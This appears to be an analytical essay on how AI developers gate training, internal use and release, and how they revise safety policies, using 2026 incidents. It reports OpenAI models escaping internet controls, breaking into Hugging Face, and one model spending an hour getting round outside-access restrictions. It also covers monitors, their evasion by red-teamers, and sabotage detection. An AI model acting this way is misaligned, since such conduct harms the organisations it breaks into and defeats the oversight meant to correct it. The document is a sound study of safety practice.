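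Outside testers have usually seen a model only at the end of this process. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that a tester can't examine from the finished model alone, such as whether monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alert.

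### What people learn only by using a model

The case for staged release is that tests never quite match the work people will give a model. A developer should therefore let a few people use it under close supervision, fix what goes wrong, and then widen access.

Suppose Heron has a fault that appears once in 2,000 sessions, and the maker's tests have missed it. If 50 employees each run ten sessions a day, they can expect to see the fault three or four times in the first two weeks. If a million customers used Heron at the same rate, the fault would appear about 5,000 times on the first day.

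OpenAI had a similar experience with an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. In one case, staff told the model to report its results only internally, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way round the restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions.

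OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of steps can be harmful even if each one looks acceptable. When staff replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks.

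This is good evidence for staged release, since the company found the faults while few people were using the model. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but others had already seen it and used the method in their own work. That was harmless, because the method was only a better way to train a small language model. If the model had published its own weights instead, OpenAI could not have undone the release by closing the page.

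Staged release therefore works best for faults that appear fairly often and do damage the developer can repair. For rare or irreversible harms, the developer has to decide beforehand, with less evidence.

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞, the main one responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A check before release would therefore never have covered it.

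The harm also happened during a test of how dangerous the model was, which OpenAI did not monitor because it underestimated the model. A developer that bases its precautions for a test on the result it expects will take too little care with models it underestimates. Monitoring every such test by default avoids this.

OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each one. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which it used to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Much of the work with Astra had also stopped. OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects to the more secure systems first, which partly addresses the worry that a pause also delays safety research.

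The new monitoring uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. It needs extra computing power equal to about 20% of what is used to run the model, excluding what is used to update its weights. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

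OpenAI said smaller runs would provide evidence about its safeguards and the models' behaviour before the largest run went ahead. It restarted the largest run on 28 August but does not seem to have published the results of the smaller ones, so outsiders can't tell what evidence of alignment persuaded it to restart. OpenAI also introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation for Astra before wider internal use.

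Another pause followed within a month. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration mistake to gain limited internet access and send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company added safeguards before resuming and had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

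The September episode is partly reassuring, because this time the monitors were on and raised the alarm quickly. But the response took well over the 30 minutes OpenAI allows for its most serious alerts, if this was one of them. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that now stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That would have helped little in September if staff spent most of the time deciding. OpenAI has also arranged for work to stop automatically when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, which is probably more useful.

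Containment and monitoring still have weaknesses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that when the company set its own models to attack its defences, they found ways out of isolated machines and new routes to the internet. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published the same month, describes three weeks of tests in which two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, found several ways an agent could have avoided the monitoring OpenAI had in July.

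### Three stages, with a review between them

In November OpenAI divided a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves from one stage to the next.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It thinks the science is not yet good enough for alignment alone to prevent harm, so it trains its most advanced models without internet access. Once deployed internally, a model can reach the internet and the company's messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Before this step, OpenAI reviews the model by testing whether it gets round restrictions and by replaying records of real programming work. From then on, it relies more on alignment, filters and monitoring. Before public release it runs more tests, including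 some by outsiders for the most capable models. After release it also investigates suspicious users.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the evidence available during development: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and audits designed to bring out misbehaviour.

The arrangement makes sense, since a developer should rely on a model's good behaviour only after collecting some evidence of it. The move to internal use is the hardest to justify, because the model's opportunities to do harm grow sharply when employees get it, and nobody has yet seen how it behaves with that much access. The company can limit the increase by starting with a few staff and few permissions, as it did when it restored access to the long-running model.

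### Anthropic's delay before pretraining

Anthropic made its decision earlier still, before pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security". Anthropic wanted time to improve the protection of the weights and the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

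Before pretraining there is no model to test, so the evidence has to come from the company's security, the behaviour of its earlier models, and a forecast of what the new one will be able to do. Outsiders can check some of this quite well, but they can learn much less about what the new model will be inclined to do. To check security, for instance, they can try to steal a harmless file that the company protects as it would protect the model's weights.

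One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would then have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be egregious and that a whistleblower would probably reveal it. The chance of a whistleblower offers some protection, but Anthropic could answer the question more directly by letting an auditor see what its computers did during those weeks.

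Even a real delay may not slow AI much. The AI Futures Project estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that a six-week delay at Anthropic would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect can be that small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue during the delay. To illustrate with invented fractions, not the forecasters' own, if three-quarters of Anthropic's progress comes from work that continues, and Anthropic accounts for a quarter of the field's progress, the field loses 42 × ¼ × ¼ days, or about 2.6.

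That estimate is a good reason not to treat one company's delay as a way to slow the field. But the estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a security flaw that someone would have used to steal the weights, the delay will have been well worth it.

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause addresses a different danger, misuse by customers. Employees can still use the new models, and the longer the pause lasts, the further the company's internal models may get ahead of those the public knows about.

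### What Google's rules would have required

Google DeepMind's written rules require Google to review its safeguards against misuse, including cyberattacks, only before release. They do not require it to find that further training is safe.

Under these rules, a model in a hacking evaluation like OpenAI's would need a safeguard review only if it had also reached a level for misalignment or automated research and Google counted the evaluation as high-risk internal use. Google may well be more careful in practice than its framework requires. Still, the July incident is a strong argument for extending the review to tests and training runs in which a capable model has tools.

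Outsiders rarely see these internal decisions, although some laws now require companies to report on them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that independent assessors work inside developers, with access like an employee's. They would examine at least the monitoring of AI agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. The work would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months, so that people can learn about problems without waiting for a release.

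### When should a model get computing power for research?

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz reports that Amodei sees this experiment as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

A 14-day wait before internal use would slow research only slightly. Suppose Heron 2 makes research 20% faster than Heron did. During the wait, staff keep using Heron and do work that would have taken 11.7 days with Heron 2, so they lose a little over two days. With a 90-day wait, they would lose 15. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. If a new model arrived every three months, each 20% better for research than the last, researchers would always be using one three generations old. They would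 work at 1/1.2³, or 58%, of the pace they could reach with the newest model.

A short wait is more useful as time for testing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum wait that would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The developer would send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact weights) and could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The hash would stop the developer from testing one version and using another. In an emergency, such as an attack by another model, the auditor could approve early use.

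The proposal would let the developer continue training the model during the wait. If the wait also stopped training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Improvements in method would also accumulate and might then produce a larger jump in ability. These are good reasons to let training continue, as long as it has safeguards of its own.

Anthropic's wait is narrower because it covers only capabilities research. A misaligned model could also do harm in other internal work, including safety research. In both schemes, the developer could let the waiting period pass without learning much about the model. A minimum wait guards against rushing, but the model should also have to pass a test before it gets access to the developer's computers.

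Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) suggests that a developer should be able to say that it did not reward the model during training for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no inclination to do so, and that the model never attempted it in internal use. The developer should also be confident that it would detect any reasoning by the model about subversion. A developer can't make the claim about internal use until people have used the model, so ordinary internal use should come before research on a successor.

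A developer can also extend trust gradually by controlling how much computing power an AI gets. Suppose Heron completes 20 experiments a day on 1% of its maker's research computers, and staff can review 200 a day. With 10% of the computers, Heron would complete as many experiments as staff can review. With 50%, it would complete 1,000 a day, and four in five would go unreviewed. The maker could therefore cap Heron's share at 10% until it has automated reviewers that it has good reason to trust.

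The maker should also measure how well the reviewers catch sabotage. Staff could hide 100 acts of sabotage in Heron's work and count how many the reviewers find. Even if they found all 100, the true miss rate could still be about 3%, and any sabotage by Heron itself might be harder to spot. The maker would be wise to keep Heron out of Heron 2's alignment training and safety tests altogether, at least at first. It would lose some useful help, since a capable model could probably improve both.

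### Evidence to ask for at each stage

The table below combines the strongest parts of these plans with the lessons of 2026. No company's rules contain everything in it. Each decision draws on the evidence listed beside it and the evidence for the decisions above it.

| Decision | Main danger | Evidence before going ahead | Reason to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start pretraining | Someone steals the weights, or the model outgrows the safeguards | A forecast of its abilities with a safety buffer, attempts by outsiders to breach security, and a record of how earlier models behaved | Testers could have taken the weights |
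| Begin or continue reinforcement learning and testing with tools | The model escapes its test environment or learns to cheat | Attacks on the containment, a review of the training tasks, monitors that catch planted violations, and a stop switch that works | A breach that nobody can explain, or a serious alert that nobody resolves in time |
| Use the model inside the company | Sabotage, leaks or unauthorised actions | Alignment tests and audits, replays of real work, and a trial with few staff and few permissions | A serious new kind of failure |
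| Give it computing power for AI research | It corrupts its successor, or research outruns human review | A period of clean internal use, a measured detection rate for planted sabotage, records that trace all its work, and a cap on its computing power | Reviewers fall behind or miss too much |
| Release it through the company's servers | Misuse on a large scale | Thorough elicitation, tests of the filters by skilled attackers, the results of internal use, and a limited first release | A reliable way past the filters, or harm above the stated limit |
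| Publish the weights | People remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies | Evidence that the risk is acceptable without safeguards, even after others have trained the model further | Any serious doubt, since this decision is final |

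## When a plan is changed, is it learning or retreat?

A condition for stopping is useful only if the company doesn't rewrite it once it applies. But every company eventually has to rewrite some of its conditions, because it chose them before it knew much about the systems they would govern. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. If it had kept the first version, it would still have to maintain a sixfold safety buffer that nobody knows how to calculate.

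The people who know best whether a threshold is in the right place usually stand to lose from keeping it. At Heron's maker, the staff who ran the trials with novices can judge better than anyone whether a gap of 10 percentage points is a warning sign. But they own shares in the company, and their colleagues want to launch Heron next month. If they can revise the threshold freely, it doesn't constrain anyone, but outsiders who have never seen the trials may keep a bad threshold or choose a worse one. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's policy is too easy to revise. He writes that the company can change the contents at any time, so anyone who relies on the policy is really relying on trust.

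### What should move a threshold?

A capability threshold stands in for a level of risk. A company should therefore move it when it learns that an ability is more or less dangerous than it had thought, or that its safeguards work better or worse. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

**odds of danger after the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if the danger is real ÷ chance of seeing it if not)**

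Suppose Heron's maker thinks there is a 40% chance that a model at its warning level would be dangerous without filters. It has said it will raise the level if its estimate falls below 5%. The figures below are invented.

| What happens | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | New probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices fail in a trial the maker planned in advance | 20% | 80% | 14% |
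| They fail in two independent trials | 4% | 64% | 4% |
| They succeed in one trial | 80% | 20% | 73% |
| Staff try five analyses and report the most reassuring | 67% | Almost 100% | 31% |
| The filters will not be ready by the launch date | 50% | 50% | 40% |

Only the two planned trials justify a higher warning level. The fourth row shows why the maker has to choose its evidence beforehand. If each analysis has a 20% chance of looking reassuring when the danger is real, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will. A missed deadline does not justify a higher level, because the filters are equally likely to be late whether the model is dangerous or harmless.

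Changing a plan because of cost is less straightforward. If the filters cost ten times as much as expected, the maker might reasonably decide to accept a slightly higher risk. But it should then raise its risk limit and say so, instead of moving the capability threshold as if it had learned that the ability was less dangerous. People outside the company could then object that they would bear most of the extra risk.

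Outsiders usually see only the change and its date. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a company has found good evidence for loosening a rule. With such evidence, the company would loosen the rule 90% of the time. Without it, the company would still loosen the rule 5% of the time in a quiet month and 50% of the time when a product is waiting. If the company loosens the rule in a quiet month, the chance that it had good evidence rises to 89%. If it does so just before a launch, the chance is 44%. The timing doesn't prove bad faith, but a company that loosens a rule just before a launch should have to publish better evidence for it.

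### Reading Anthropic's changelog

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a changelog that gives reasons for most of the changes since 2023. Readers can compare those reasons with what happened before and after each change.

In October 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint", which called only for more testing and faster preparation. It said it had chosen the original level so that it would have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. A suspicious reader would guess that its models were getting close to the threshold. In the changelog, Anthropic reports a change of mind but cites no new evidence about the danger. But it added a threshold for AI research at the same time, and later events mostly support its judgement. By February 2026, according to Mowshowitz, the company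 had stopped checking for autonomy and assumed that its models had it. Models with a good deal of autonomy have since broken into other organisations' systems, but none has caused a catastrophe by copying itself. The original threshold was probably too low, although Anthropic hadn't shown this when it made the change.

In the same revision, Anthropic replaced fixed tests with an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The worry is that a company can fail a fixed test but can always write an argument that convinces itself. The best evidence in Anthropic's favor came seven months later, when it couldn't make the case that Claude Opus 4 was far enough from the weapons threshold and applied the stronger safeguards. With a fixed test, it might have released the model without them.

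The new standard worked less well for AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its lower research threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming hard and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, the company had promised a report on sabotage risk for every clearly more capable successor, and it published one for Opus 4.6. So the change to an affirmative case looks like learning, as long as the company accepts the consequences when it can't make that case.

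The third change came in March 2025, when Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below. Its reason was that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. That is a good argument against levels but a poor one against a deadline, because Anthropic could have promised to define the next threshold for each danger before a model reached the current one. Instead, it promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. It made this change two months before it first applied ASL-3, which is about when the old promise would have required it to define the next level.

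Anthropic had done part of the work by then. The March revision added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes with moderate resources, and gave more detail on the safeguards for AI research, so the company probably wasn't just trying to avoid the subject. Still, it gave up a date that outsiders could check and didn't replace it with anything as definite, so this change was partly a retreat.

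The change to the security standard is the hardest to defend. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote, and later that month it applied the standard for the first time.

Anthropic's main reason was that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give many people access to a model without safeguards. It also argued that few employees would be able to steal the weights, and that its threat models for AI research generally involved sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require stealing them.

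These reasons concern danger, as reasons for changing a safety rule should. But one thief who published the weights could give everybody an unguarded model, so it isn't very comforting that few people could steal them. The reasons also weren't new. Anthropic had reviewed which attackers the standard covered in October 2024, and the changelog lists nothing it had learned about insiders since. The most obvious change since that review was that the standard was about to apply. The record doesn't show whether Anthropic could have met the old wording, but the revision looks more like fitting a rule to existing security than responding to evidence.

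### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic has had the most trouble with automated research. Its February 2026 rewrite dropped the lower threshold, the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work, two weeks after the company said this ability was becoming hard to rule out. The timing looks bad, but that threshold mainly required Anthropic to identify the risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them, and it still does this in its risk reports.

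Anthropic then revised the higher threshold twice. The February text referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which models improve. In April Anthropic said it had meant the second, which is much harder to reach. In July it excluded cases where AI speeds up research but overall progress stays level, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement.

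Both explanations are plausible, and both changes resolved a doubt in a way that made the threshold harder to cross. The July version took effect on July 8, and the August risk report covered models as of a week later. METR later thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold anyway. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

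The company's announcement in November that it had met the threshold is good evidence that the revisions were honest attempts to define something difficult. If it had been trying to avoid the threshold, it would hardly have made that announcement. It based the announcement on what it expected from future models, which its wording, "observe or expect", allowed.

The evidence is not conclusive, because crossing the threshold now demands much less of a company. Under the 2023 policy, a company that crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards had to pause. Now it mainly has to carry out plans it has already made and, in some cases, get an outside review. Anthropic also announced the crossing quietly. Zinner found it in the second amendment to a share prospectus, which also dropped a sentence saying that no current model exceeded the threshold. He found no separate announcement in the company's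 newsroom or on its policy page.

The definition of a dangerous model has also changed in a way that tightens the rules. In February, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons referred to damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The July text says "comparable to or worse than", so less destructive weapons now count. But the model must now be able to replace one of the world's leading specialists, which may be harder for a model to meet than the original test.

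### When the company misses its own deadline

In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of four ways in which it had fallen short of its first policy:

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said the extra time had produced better tests.
- It had replaced some of the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether it had to.
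- Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated the model was low.
- In one area it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and had relied on rough predictions.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe, which is probably true of a three-day delay. In response to the weak elicitation, it began to track the gaps. For the other three lapses, it changed or clarified the rules by lengthening the testing interval to six months, resolving the ambiguity and no longer requiring the buffer.

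A missed deadline can be a sign of a bad rule. If frequent testing left Anthropic's teams too little time to improve the tests, that is evidence about how well the rule worked. But missing a deadline by three days supports an interval slightly longer than three months, not one twice as long. To justify six months, Anthropic needed to show that a model was unlikely to become dangerous in that time, and it had just said that it couldn't predict this confidently.

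The company deserves credit for publishing the list. Without the list, outsiders would have seen the new interval and the reason for it, but not the missed deadline.

### How firmly do published plans bind?

In the most detailed comparison of companies' promises, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, grouped into four equally weighted subjects: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one it fully met. Phrases such as "we may consider" earned less than firm promises. One researcher scored the first three subjects and another scored governance, then two more checked the results for consistency.

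| | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% |
| Cohere, the lowest | 8% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% |

The last row shows that a company could score three times the median only by copying its competitors' best promises. The largest gap is in governance, where companies could adopt practices from banks and nuclear operators.

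The frameworks were weakest at looking for dangers that nobody had listed. Nine of the twelve scored zero on this, and the others scored no more than 10%. For measures against loss of control, the median score was 6%. As far as their frameworks showed, more than half the companies had no executive in charge of risk and no internal audit of it. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

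Ten of the twelve did score at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead. They tend to be clear about who decides but vague about what would stop them from going ahead. Most of them word their commitments so that pausing is left to their discretion. A company with such a plan rarely needs to break or even revise it.

These scores measure companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company that writes little does badly, and a careless one can do well by promising a lot. The researchers also checked only whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good. Other rankings, unlike this one, put Google well ahead of Meta. SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped write G42's framework, which came third, though the study discloses this and publishes the reasons for every score. The scores apply to Anthropic's policy before its 2026 rewrite,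 so they don't show whether the company would still come first.

Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of two frameworks. In its draft of February 2025, xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify the police immediately in some cases. In the final version, published in August, it said only that it "may" do these things. xAI also removed the draft's capability thresholds for cyberattacks, which the results of Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded. It had released Grok 4 without a model card, though it had promised to share its test results. The first document was only a draft, but xAI gave no reasons for the changes, and removing a limit after a product has exceeded it looks like a retreat.

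Google's third framework replaced a definite measure for AI research, such as twice the rate of progress between 2020 and 2024, with a comparison to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Anthropic's difficulties suggest that Google may have had a good reason to avoid a precise rate. A good reason for removing the councils' names is harder to think of, and Google explained neither change. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may improve its internal practice while it simplifies its public documents. Unless Google explains the changes, outsiders cannot tell whether it did so.

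When the study appeared, six companies that had made the Seoul commitments still had no published framework to revise: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

Anthropic's record is mixed but better documented. It published the sabotage report it had promised and met its goal for internal red-teaming early, but it also left some of its biological weapons filters off for eleven months without noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company then raised its rating of that risk in hindsight. Anthropic has been better at producing documents on time than at keeping safeguards running, which makes sense because everyone can see when a report is late, while a filter can fail unnoticed unless somebody checks it.

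### Rules for revising a plan

Six rules would make it easier to tell learning from retreat. The table compares them with the cases above and with Anthropic's current policy, since that policy is the most detailed.

| Rule | What Anthropic requires now | What the rule would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Say in advance what evidence would reopen a threshold | No such list | Anthropic would have needed new facts about theft before it excluded insiders |
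| Give notice before a looser rule takes effect | Publication on or before the day itself | With 30 days' notice, the insider change would have started on 13 June 2025, after the release of Claude Opus 4 |
| Have people who don't profit from the product approve it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust | The Trust could have refused to give up the deadline for defining the next level |
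| Ask for stronger evidence to loosen a rule than to tighten it | An effort not to lower roadmap goals just because the company missed them, but nothing similar for thresholds | The testing interval would probably have grown by weeks, not months |
| Publish a comparison of the old and new versions | A changelog | xAI and Google would have had to explain what they removed |
| Review the plan after an incident or near miss | Risk reports must describe lapses, but a lapse doesn't reopen the policy | The discovery that filters were off would have led to a review of how the company checks all its safeguards |

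The rule about evidence matters most, because the others mainly help people enforce it. In 2025 Anthropic adopted a weak version of this rule, promising to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That at least set an occasion for revision, but the current policy doesn't repeat the promise.

A company should have to give notice only when it loosens a rule. If it discovers that a threshold is too high, it should lower the threshold the same day. It may also need to loosen a rule quickly, for example so that a capable model can help repair systems under attack. An exception that expires after a few weeks would allow this, provided that only someone without a stake in the product can renew it.

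Finding such a person is difficult. The members of Anthropic's Trust have no financial interest in the company, but Anthropic only has to consult them about changes to the policy, and the Trust depends on the company for information. The Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, is one of Anthropic's founders. Brinsa reports that when METR complained about how much evidence the company had redacted from its assessment, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. The second reason may well be a good one for safety too, but McCandlish, who has to weigh it, is also responsible for proposing changes to the thresholds.

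Anthropic could let the Trust veto any looser threshold, after advice from outside reviewers, because a threshold deserves at least as much scrutiny as a report about it. Anthropic already lets the Trust request an outside review of a risk report, and such reviews can have an effect. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers first concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. They then published a second review that took account of planned changes, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match.

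Publishing a comparison of the old and new versions is the easiest rule to follow, and Anthropic mostly follows it. Its policy page links to a marked-up copy for each of the four updates since February, and the August risk report has a section on how the thresholds had changed. But in May the page listed no marked-up copy for either of the two large revisions, versions 2.0 and 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be almost unreadable anyway, and a table showing what happened to each old promise would be more useful. Mowshowitz compiled something like this for version 3.0, and noted that version 3.0 had dropped nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks and the checkpoints based on computing power.

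A serious objection to making rules harder to loosen than to tighten is that it may discourage companies from adopting strict ones. If Heron's maker knows it will need two trials and someone else's permission to undo a stricter threshold, it may never adopt one. It might also start with a weak plan so that it has nothing to loosen. The maker could avoid the first problem by tightening its threshold for six months at a time, with the old one returning unless the company renews the change. The second problem is harder to solve from inside the company, which is one reason to want a regulator to set minimum standards.

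When a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He would like developers to honour the threshold even when they think the crossing shouldn't count. He also expects them to take precautions when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold.

It seems right to keep the threshold fixed for a model that has just crossed it. The company can still revise the threshold for later models if the evidence supports a change. It would pay for some unnecessary safeguards or release a product a few weeks later, but nobody could accuse it of changing the threshold to allow that release. In May 2025, Anthropic could have kept requiring protection against sophisticated insiders for Claude Opus 4 and dropped the requirement only for later models. If its security wasn't yet good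 enough to meet that requirement, it would have had to delay the model or admit that it was making an exception.
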